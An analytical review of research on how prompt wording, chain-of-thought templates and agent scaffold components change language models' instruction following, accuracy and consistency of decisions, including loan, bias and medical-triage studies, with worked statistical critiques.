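Many prompts also contain instructions about the reply, such as a word limit. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how chain-of-thought reasoning affects compliance with such instructions. It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that software can check, and ComplexBench, in which some constraints depend on others. The prompt template told the model to think step by step about the constraints, and to put its thoughts after "THINK:" and its reply after "ANSWER:".

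Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in all of them on ComplexBench, but the size of the drop varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went only from 90.6% to 90.2%, which could easily be chance. Training a model to reason did not remove the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on another model's reasoning, fell from 30.9% to 25.1%. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning mode lowered its score by less than a point on each benchmark.

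Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning had made a difference. Reasoning helped with unusual details. For example, when asked to end a cover letter with an exact phrase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after it, but with reasoning turned on it added nothing. Reasoning hurt when the model planned its content carefully but then exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

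Some of the losses may come from grading. In one example, the model had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku has no commas, but the English reasoning before it does, and the grading software marked the comma ban as broken. Yet it also marked the reply as entirely in Italian, so it is unclear which text it checked. Li and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

Li and colleagues also tried reflection, sending the model's reasoning and reply back to it with an instruction to check every constraint and revise if necessary. On IFEval, this beat plain chain-of-thought in 11 of 14 models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% with chain-of-thought to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it reached with no reasoning prompt. But Llama-3.2-1B fell further, from 40.7% to 34.9%, and on the harder ComplexBench, reflection lowered compliance in ten models. A separate classifier that decided for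 each prompt whether to ask for reasoning worked most consistently, but the researchers had to train a new one for every model.

### Constraints that lower accuracy

Interference also runs the other way. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took tasks that a model had already solved and added constraints that its own solution already met. If the solution ran to 20 sentences, for instance, a constraint might ask for at least 18. They added up to five constraints at once, covering length, keywords, method, style and structure. Their measure is the share of solved tasks that the model still solves:

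SustainScore = E[J(M(x ⊕ C))],

where x is a task from the solved set, C the added constraints, M(x ⊕ C) the model's reply to both together, and J is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems it had solved before, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions that combine several facts. GLM-Z1-32B still solved only 38.2% of its programming tasks. In one maths problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. Claude had to write at least 18 sentences with clear headings and avoid the word "metal". It correctly worked out the three numbers as 40, 36 and 46, but then gave their total as 86, which leaves out Monic's crabs. The correct total is 122.

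Qi and colleagues checked whether longer prompts alone could explain such failures. They had a model pad the original maths problems to the same length without adding constraints. They also tried a template that told the model to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints. The table gives the percentage of originally solved problems that each model still solved.

| Model | Padded problem, no constraints | Constraints | Constraints, think first |
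|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

They call the effect of padding negligible, but it accounts for about half or more of the total loss in every model except GLM-Z1-32B. The constraints themselves lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. The last column shows the effect of a reasoning template, "think first", which lowered the score of either GLM-Z1-32B or Qwen3-32B by 12 points and left the other's unchanged, although the two models are similar in size and both trained to reason.

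The measure can also detect only losses, because it includes only tasks that were solved without the constraints. It leaves out problems that the constraints might have helped to solve. Claude had originally solved 45.1% of the questions that combine facts. If the constraints turned about 12% of its failures into successes, they would make up for the whole loss. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, found that constraining a model's answers helps in some cases and hurts in others, and that it is hard to predict which.

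Some answers fail even though the reasoning is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a C function that tests whether two intervals overlap, with the word "close" in a function or variable name. Its logic was right, but it renamed the function to include the word, so software that calls the function by its original name won't find it. Models that reason at length often made this kind of error, while those that answer directly more often got the reasoning wrong.

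### Two opposite findings about attention

Both teams looked for the cause in the models' attention, and their results seem to conflict. In failed cases, Li and colleagues found less attention to the constraints, while Qi and colleagues found more.

Li and colleagues averaged the attention weight on each constraint token while the model wrote its answer:

α_t = (1/|C|) Σ_{j∈C} a_t(j),

where C is the set of constraint tokens and a_t(j) is the weight on token j at step t. Chain-of-thought lowered this average in most cases, and lowered it more where reasoning had reduced compliance than where it had helped. Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. The weights over the whole context add up to 1, so a passage of reasoning leaves less for everything else. That wouldn't by itself explain the difference between helpful and harmful cases, since the length of the reasoning was not meaningfully related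 to compliance. The published measurements come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Qi and colleagues corrected for the length of the context. At each step they took the smallest set of tokens T_t that holds half of the attention, and compared the share of constraint tokens in it with their share of the whole context of N_t tokens:

s_t = (|T_t ∩ C| / |T_t|) / (|C| / N_t).

A score of 1 means that constraints appear among the most attended tokens as often as expected by chance. In seven models tested on maths tasks, failed replies scored higher than successful ones, especially towards the end.

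These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues counted broken constraints, while Qi and colleagues counted wrong answers. A model that gives too little weight to a ban on commas may use a comma, and one that gives it too much may get the sum wrong. But both results are correlations, because neither team changed the model's attention directly to see whether the answers improved. A model that was already going wrong might attend differently as a result.

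### Whether one template suits several models

Battle and Gollapudi made an early attempt to find a system prompt that works everywhere. They combined five openings (such as "You are an expert mathematician."), three task descriptions and four endings (such as "This will be fun!") into 60 system messages. With chain-of-thought on 100 problems, scores ranged from 35% to 44% for Mistral-7B, from 41% to 49% for Llama2-13B and from 62% to 70% for Llama2-70B. An empty system message scored worst on Mistral but close to the best on Llama2-13B. Without chain-of-thought, no message did better than an empty one on Llama2-70B. They concluded that there may be no real trend in the results.

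The differences between the messages' scores could also be due to chance. The standard deviation across the 60 messages was under 2 points for each model, and 60 draws from a normal distribution that narrow would typically span about 8 points. The best messages don't stand out from the rest, so it is unsurprising that they differed between models. They also did badly on new questions. Llama2-70B's best message scored 70% on the first 100 GSM8K problems but 39% on another 100. The second set may have been harder, though a prompt that an optimiser had tuned on that set scored 61% on it and 60% on the first.

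A newer test found differences too large for that explanation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, ran nine reasoning procedures on five open models, with 120 maths problems each. Here are four of the procedures, with accuracy in percent. (The fifth model, Mistral 7B, never got above 20%.)

| Template | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 Mini Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.5 | 69.2 |
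| Concise steps | 72.5 | 65.8 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Terse drafts of each step | 46.7 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 81.7 |
| Draft of key steps | 73.3 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 68.3 |

When asked for terse drafts instead of full steps, Qwen solved 5 problems it had missed with full steps but failed 37 it had solved, while Phi solved 20 it had missed and failed 5 it had solved. The rank correlation between two models' orderings of the nine procedures averaged 0.39 across the four models in the table and was slightly negative for Gemma and Phi. On Qwen, step-by-step thinking and the draft of key steps each solved 88 problems, including ten that the other did not.

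To find out why brevity helped Phi, Zhang and Zhang ran further tests with a template that asks for at most three short lines of reasoning. Qwen replied with about four tokens, typically little more than an answer, and so left out the working it needed. Phi, which is trained to reason, never kept to three lines, but its replies of around 940 tokens were still shorter than usual.

Writing less helped Phi mainly because the scaffold capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and Phi often hit that limit before finishing when it wrote out full steps. In one set of 60 problems, the short template fixed 14 answers, 12 of them in replies that had previously hit the limit and now ended normally. On 60 new problems, the gain averaged 18.3 points over three runs, but only 6.7 when the limit was raised to 4,096 tokens. Qwen lost more than 50 points under either limit.

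The scoring software also inflated Phi's gain, because it accepted a matching number from the middle of the model's reasoning. In the first run on the fresh problems, the software recorded a gain of 13.3 points. When one of the researchers checked whether each reply gave a correct final answer, the gain was between 3.3 and 10 points, too small to distinguish from chance on 60 problems. A developer who had tested only Phi with the shorter limit could have concluded that brief reasoning improves accuracy, even though raising the limit would have given much of the same benefit.

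### From one model to its successor

Some of the benefit of tuning a prompt for one model often carries over to others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that prompts optimised on chess puzzles for one model raised another model's average score in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice distilled from a model's own reasoning produced an average gain of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for advice distilled from another model's reasoning. The other model's advice slightly lowered the average on two of four kinds of task. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though less, and a few did worse than the optimiser's starting prompt.

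*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a less encouraging result. When system prompts tuned for one model were used on another, scores fell by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one text follows from another. The paper suggests that tuning adapts a prompt to one model's mistakes, and other models make different ones. Few-shot examples may transfer better. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), examples cut down to the minimum for one model usually worked on the others, although one set from Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all the others.

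Even a newer version of the same model can get items wrong that the older version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed the model version in a task where models judge how relevant documents are to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the items that the older version had judged correctly. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0, that share was 22.6%. Of two established prompts, one produced much higher rates than the other in nearly every model family. A template that passed its tests on the old model therefore needs testing again on the new one, item by item, even when the new model is stronger.

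Few developers seem to do this. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects responded when a provider withdrew a model. Most moved to another model from the same provider, typically the designated successor. Only 8% of the recorded changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. *Prompt Migration* (2025), from the software company Tursio, describes a more careful routine: run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, repeat until everything passes, and then run the regression tests. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut the work to a couple of weeks. But the routine changes a prompt only after a test fails, so an instruction that the old model needed and the new one doesn't will stay in the prompt as long as the tests pass. To learn what harm it does, developers would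 also have to run the new model without it.

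## When rewording changes a decision

People also ask models questions that have no answer key, such as whether a firm should hire an applicant. If a new wording turns a yes into a no, nobody can score the change as better or worse. The change still matters to the applicant, since nothing about her is different. The share of verdicts that flip also sets a minimum for the error rate. If two equivalent wordings produce opposite verdicts on 20% of cases, and each case has only one right verdict, then one of the wordings is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%, whatever the right verdicts are.

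### Three measures of a changed verdict

Suppose that two models judge four loan applications, ten times with the original wording and ten times with a paraphrase. These are invented numbers of approvals out of ten:

| Application | Model A, original | Model A, paraphrase | Model B, original | Model B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
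| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The paraphrase reverses two of Model A's four decisions, but the average approval rate doesn't show this because it is the same in every column for both models. The share of decisions that change does show it, but can't distinguish Model A from Model B. Model B is in effect tossing a coin, so a tester who ran each wording only once would expect half of its decisions to change too. Only consistency across repeated runs of one prompt separates the two cases, because Model A always repeats its verdict and Model B does so half the time.

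Some algebra shows how to correct for this. If a model approves an application with probability p under one wording and q under the other, single runs of the two wordings disagree with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1−p) or 2q(1−q). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

(p − q)²,

which is zero unless the wording matters. So a tester has to run the original prompt at least twice to know how many changes to blame on the paraphrase.

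Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, similarly split the variance of a model's answers into a part due to what the user wants, a part due to phrasing and a remainder. If each application counts as a separate request, half of Model A's variance comes from the applications and half from the phrasing, while all of Model B's is remainder. They tested five Llama and Gemma models on prompts reworded by translating them through several languages and back into English. The request usually accounted for more of the variance in the larger models than in the smaller ones, though the gains were uneven and often modest.

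A model's average score can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question test five times and always scored between 60% and 62%. It got four more questions right on the fifth attempt than on the fourth, but a third of its answers changed between the two.

### Bias in decisions about people

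In an early Anthropic study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether Claude 2.0 favoured some groups of people, and whether the result depended on how the question was worded. A language model drafted 96 templates for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, a work visa or parole. The researchers kept 70, and in each of these a yes is good for the person concerned. Combining nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 questions in total.

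They recorded the model's probability of answering yes, p, and converted it to log odds, log(p/(1−p)). A group's *discrimination score* is roughly the average difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old white man. A score of zero means equal treatment, and a score of +1 would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured older people. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the question conveyed race and gender only through a name.

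A language model then rewrote the templates in several ways:

- in the first person, as if the applicant were asking
- as a formal list of bullet points
- as a list of pros and cons
- with emotional lines such as "This choice is incredibly important"
- sloppily, with typos and missing words

Another version hinted at a preference, such as one for a "clean-cut all-American type". Not all of these changes preserve meaning, since sorting facts into pros and cons adds a judgement about them. The direction of the bias still held in every version, but the bias was larger with emotional wording and smaller with the formal list.

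This is good evidence that the bias was not caused by one particular phrasing, but it concerns differences between groups, and individual decisions can change while those differences stay the same. Suppose the model gives a man a 60% probability of a yes and an otherwise identical woman 71%, a difference of 0.5 in log odds. A rewrite that lowers both log odds by 1 reduces the probabilities to 36% and 48%. The discrimination score is still 0.5, but both people are now more likely to get a no than a yes.

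Tamkin and colleagues had no answer key to check against when they tried to reduce the bias by adding instructions. Two of the best instructions, one of which said that discrimination was illegal, cut the average score to about 0.15. To check that the decisions were still useful, the researchers measured their correlation with the original decisions, which was about 0.92. Correlation is a limited check, because it would be perfect even if every probability had fallen by the same amount. Changing the style of the question also moved the discrimination score about as much as adding the instructions did, so a developer who makes both changes at once can't tell which one reduced the bias.

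### Medical advice

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models descriptions of patients and asked three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test, scan or referral. GPT-4o had rewritten the descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. There was no answer key, so three physicians judged each original description, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

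GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the originals, and the physicians scored 90.5%. The colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest score on the originals, but its score never dropped by more than 3.6 points.

A rewrite might have changed a medically important detail, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

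| | Manage at home | Visit | Test, scan or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' answers were steady partly because the researchers dropped the cases where the majority opinion had changed. The models' losses are still real, since random variation between runs would not explain a loss of 16 points. A second run on the original text should score about the same as the first. The losses are also net of any improvements, so the share of recommendations that changed is at least as large as the loss and may be much larger.

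Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, which wastes appointments and tests, and the rewrites often made this worse. Some rewrites of the question about managing at home also made Qwen2.5-32B fail to recommend necessary care considerably more often, which delays treatment.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns of much graver consequences on weaker evidence. He tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on samples of 100 exam questions, replacing medical terms with synonyms (such as "pyrexia" for "fever") or restructuring sentences. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% on the originals to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with restructured sentences. In one alarming example, the model switched its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs after a change in sentence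 structure. But Alkaeed doesn't say how often diagnoses changed, and on his own 0-to-1 stability scale, none of the averages falls below "moderately stable". Some of the edits may also have changed the meaning of the question, since one of his examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope".

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a phrase stating the patient's age, race and sex in front of 150 medical exam questions and found that 20.3% of six models' answers changed. However, the phrase added information and sometimes conflicted with the question, for example by describing a 45-year-old before a case about a newborn. They also compared all six versions of each question with a single baseline answer, so one unusual baseline answer could produce six apparent changes.

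*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested whether patients get different answers if they ask about a treatment in a positive or a negative way. A second model judged which way the evidence in each answer pointed. Pairs of answers to oppositely framed questions agreed 72.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% in the baseline condition, so framing accounts for 3 percentage points of the disagreement. Without the baseline, the full 27.6% disagreement could be mistaken for an effect of framing. In conversations of several turns, framing accounts for nearly 8 points, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%.

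The right baseline also depends on the model and the task. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review, cites a study in which researchers repeated queries about breast cancer patients and found only 32% of ChatGPT's responses fully consistent. In another study, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

### Asking for the larger or the smaller

Logic alone is sometimes enough to show that a model's verdicts are inconsistent, without any panel. If a model answers that the Nile is longer than the Danube, it should also name the Danube when asked which is shorter. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters such questions about ten quantities, including the length of rivers and the height of buildings. For each pair, they used three templates to ask for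 the larger and three to ask for the smaller, and they used each template with the names in both orders.

Accuracy tended to be lower when the question asked for the smaller one. The gap was narrower in larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B. The three templates that asked for the same thing usually produced the same answer, and did so more often in larger models.

A model can be about equally accurate on two wordings of a question and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose it is asked which of two rivers is longer and, separately, which is shorter, and it answers each question correctly for 70% of the pairs of rivers. Whenever it gets only one question right, it contradicts itself by naming the same river as both longer and shorter. This never happens if it gets the same pairs wrong on both questions, but it happens for 60% of all pairs if it gets entirely different pairs wrong.

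The order of the names mattered more than any other surface cue. Lehmann and colleagues measured each cue's effect on a set of questions balanced so that the cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. The models often had the information they needed. When they were asked for each river's length separately, their figures ranked the pairs more accurately than their direct comparisons did. When the Qwen3 models reasoned first, their comparisons became 5 to 9 points more accurate and agreed more with their own figures, though some contradictions remained.

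### A check that found no reliable shift

Newer models have also passed a paraphrase test. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProtectionBench, a set of 285 questions about what to deal with first. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. Human raters always chose the object, while the models often chose the person or animal. Li and colleagues do not treat either choice as morally correct.

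To check whether the wording mattered, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase every question. Two other models judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. Both approved 262 paraphrases. Four models then answered each paraphrase four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal first, in percent, with changes in percentage points. The last column uses the width of the intervals to estimate the true shift that would have had an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, about 2.8 standard errors.

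| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change | 95% interval | Detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 | 7 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6 | 73.0 | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 | 23 |

All four intervals include zero, so the test found no reliable shift. A large change in the average is unlikely for DeepSeek and Kimi. For Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options, the test would probably have missed a shift of 10 points and had only about an even chance of detecting one of 16. The intervals are wide because the 262 questions come from only 34 distinct situations, repeated with one breed of dog or one person swapped for another.

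The check also compares only averages. GLM put the person or animal first at least once in four runs on 105 questions (40.08%) both before and after paraphrasing. These could be the same 105 questions, or the paraphrases could have changed the outcome on as many as 210. Li and colleagues don't report how many changed. Their paraphrases also kept the two possible actions in the original order, so the check didn't test the effect of changing the order, which was the largest effect in the comparisons of rivers and buildings.

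Counting the items on which the choice changed would again require a baseline, because some of these models often give opposite answers to the same prompt. In the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and dots3-note-prev chose the person or animal at almost the same rate, 31% and 32%. But Sol made the same choice in all four runs on 92% of questions, while dots3 did so on only 30%. These figures imply that two runs of an unchanged question would give opposite choices about 4 or 5% of the time for Sol, and between 35% and 47% of the time for dots3.

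Changes in content had much clearer effects than paraphrases. Li and colleagues inserted one sentence into a model's partly written reasoning and let the model continue. In four models, a sentence that put living beings before property raised the share of choices that did so by 19 to 38 percentage points, compared with a neutral sentence of the same length. In three Qwen models that had written such a rule on their own, replacing it with a neutral sentence lowered the share by 10 to 15 points, while paraphrasing it did not have the same effect.

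## Thirty-two combinations of five scaffold components

A scaffold usually gives the model several standing instructions at once, and an instruction that helps on its own may not help alongside others. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu of Amazon tested this by running an agent with every possible combination of five common parts:

- planning (P): before each action, work out what information is missing and how best to find it
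- tool use (T): search for an entry, look up a keyword, or finish with an answer
- memory (M): keep track of confirmed facts, past searches and missing information
- structured reasoning (SR): at each step, set out the evidence, the gaps, the reasoning and the next step
- reflection (R): after each observation, ask whether it helped and whether to search differently or submit an answer

Each component is a paragraph of 258 to 447 characters in the system prompt. The memory component is only an instruction to take notes and stores nothing outside the context. Every component except tool use is therefore a reasoning template. These templates overlap, because planning, memory and structured reasoning all include an instruction to identify what the model doesn't yet know.

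Liu used 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions, such as the one about the town hall's architect, require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The HotpotQA score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the answer key. The GSM8K score is the share of correct answers. The agent could take up to four steps and write up to 256 tokens in each. In the table of main results, each seed is one run with its own random choices.

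| Model and task | Seeds | Tool use only | Best smaller scaffold | All five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 10 | 0.233 | 0.233 (T) | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 (T+SR+R) | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 1 | 0.369 | 0.441 (T+R) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 1 | 0.396 | at most 0.398 | 0.398 |

Two Qwen models, tested with only a few of the combinations, also scored higher on HotpotQA with tools alone than with all five components. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.226 with tools alone and 0.161 with all five, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.233 and 0.218. Liu also tried eight scaffolds on Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that scores barely changed, whether the scaffold had one component or five.

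The best evidence that extra components can hurt comes from the ten seeds on Llama-3.1-8B. Tool use alone beat the full scaffold on eight of them (p = 0.023). Liu had singled out tool use after seeing the results for one of these seeds, but the difference remains just significant without that seed (p = 0.046). In the ten-seed results, the full scaffold and nine others that add components to tool use all have lower averages than tool use alone. Six of these ten differences have p < 0.05, but only two remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

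Liu also stresses that in every setting, at least one smaller scaffold matched or beat the full one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 16 of the 32 combinations include tool use, and if all 16 were equally good, the full scaffold would come first by luck only one time in 16.

### Two ablations of the same agent

With Llama-3.1-8B and the same seed, adding structured reasoning to a HotpotQA agent that has only tools lowers its score from 0.284 to 0.217, but removing it from the full agent also lowers the score, from 0.210 to 0.142. A developer who ran only the first test would leave structured reasoning out, while one who ran only the second would keep it.

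Liu published all 32 single-seed scores for each Llama model on HotpotQA, so anyone can do the same for the other parts. The table shows how much each part changes the score when added to tool use alone and when added to the other four.

| Part | 8B, joins tool use | 8B, joins last | 70B, joins tool use | 70B, joins last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.080 | −0.003 | +0.030 | −0.033 |
| Memory | −0.104 | −0.044 | +0.043 | −0.062 |
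| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.022 | −0.011 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.072 | −0.057 |

On the 8B model, a developer who starts from tool use would reject the other four parts. On the 70B model, the same developer would find that every part helps, while a developer who starts from the full scaffold would find that every part hurts. The verdicts on structured reasoning are exactly opposite on the two models.

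Much of this pattern may be due to chance. The four losses in the first column are all measured from a single run with tool use alone. That run scored 0.284, well above the ten-seed average of 0.233, which made every addition look harmful. With the ten-seed averages, adding planning lowers the score by 0.011, memory by 0.006, structured reasoning by 0.018 and reflection by 0.040, and only the loss from reflection is statistically significant. Liu gives no ten-seed average for the full scaffold without structured reasoning, so it is unclear whether the two developers would still disagree after ten runs each.

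### The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection

On the 8B model, structured reasoning and reflection each lower the score of the tool-using agent, but together they do little harm. If their effects were additive, the agent with both would score 0.217 + 0.212 − 0.284 = 0.145. It scores 0.271, so given tool use, the interaction is

0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126.

Liu highlights a larger number, a three-way term of +0.175, which measures how much the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection changes when the agent also has tools. The interaction is +0.126 with tools and 0.054 − 0.099 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.048 without them. The difference is 0.174, which matches Liu's figure apart from rounding. The 95% interval for the three-way term runs from +0.004 to +0.352, and Liu calls the finding exploratory.

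Ten seeds shrink the interaction considerably. With the averages in place of the single scores, it becomes

0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = +0.045,

so the single seed had overstated it almost threefold. Judging by how much Liu's scores vary between seeds, an interaction from one seed has a standard error of about 0.07, if the runs vary independently. With ten seeds, the standard error is about 0.02, which puts +0.045 roughly two standard errors from zero. There may be a real effect, but it is a modest one.

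It also doesn't appear in other settings. The same calculation gives +0.006 when the 8B agent has memory as well as tools, and −0.022 for the 70B model with tools. The three-way term is close to zero on GSM8K.

### One number for each part

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, summarises a part's contribution in one number. Take an agent with none of the five parts, add them in a random order, and note how much the score changes when part i joins. The average change over all 120 possible orders is the Shapley value of part i:

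φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (4 − |S|)! / 5! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ),

where S runs over the 16 sets of parts that don't include i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the score with those parts. Liu calculated these values for the 8B model.

| Part | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
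| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

A component's Shapley value is a weighted average, so it doesn't describe any particular agent. The two comparisons with by far the most weight are adding the component to an empty scaffold and adding it to the other four. Each counts for a fifth, because in a random order a component comes first one time in five and last one time in five. These two comparisons supply about 0.024 of structured reasoning's total of 0.028 on HotpotQA. Structured reasoning lowers performance when added to tool use alone, but that comparison counts for only a twentieth. A developer whose agent has only tools would therefore be wrong to add structured reasoning just because its Shapley value is positive.

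### Adding parts one at a time

Developers rarely test 32 combinations. They usually add a part, keep it if the score rises, and try the next. This is safe if the parts have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call *submodularity*. It means that a part never helps a larger scaffold more than it helps a smaller one inside it:

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(L ∪ {i}) − f(L) whenever L contains all of S and i is not in L.

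Under this condition, a component that hurts the agent now can't help after others are added, so a developer can reject it permanently. If the condition doesn't hold, two components may help only as a pair. On HotpotQA, structured reasoning and reflection together brought the tool-using agent's score back to 0.271. If they had raised it to 0.300, the agent with both would have been the best, but a developer who tried them separately would have rejected both.

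Liu claims that this happens on GSM8K because a search that starts from tool use stops at 0.22, where every addition lowers the score. But in Liu's own figures, adding reflection raises the score from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best score of all 32 combinations. On HotpotQA, a search that always adds the most helpful part also reaches the best single-seed score for both Llama models.

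Removing parts one at a time leads to a different agent than adding them one at a time. On the 8B model, taking memory out of the full scaffold raises the score from 0.210 to 0.254, and taking out planning as well raises it to 0.271. Any further removal lowers the score, so this search stops with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, while the search that adds parts stops with tool use alone. The two agents average 0.220 and 0.233 over ten seeds, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45), so neither is demonstrably better.

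To test for diminishing returns in general, Liu checked the inequality in all 325 cases possible with the five parts. It failed in 183 (56%, with an interval from 43% to 66%). If the effects were exactly additive, the two sides would be equal and noise would break the inequality half the time, so this count is not evidence of interactions. Liu accepts that the rate may not differ from 50% and relies instead on a ratio of gains, which should be at least 1 under diminishing returns. Its median is 0.52. But when two gains are both close to zero, noise makes their ratio negative about as often as positive, which also pulls the median below 1.

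Among the 20 largest failures of the inequality, 18 are sign flips. In Liu's example, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when it is added to tool use, but raises it by 0.094 when it is added to planning, tool use and reflection. Over ten seeds, the loss shrinks to 0.018, and the agent with all four components, whose score of 0.254 produced the gain, averages only 0.170. None of the 20 cases is significant on its own after correction for the 325 comparisons. The largest gaps in noisy data are usually ones that noise has widened, so the top 20 would probably include sign flips even if the components didn't interact.

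### A good fit that depends on one part

The paper draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. One is that sign flips make any fixed ranking of parts unreliable. The other is that developers can judge each part independently, because an additive model fits the scores well. That model gives each part one fixed effect:

f(S) = c + Σ_i w_i s_i,

where s_i is 1 if the scaffold includes part i and 0 if it doesn't. It explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores of the 8B model.

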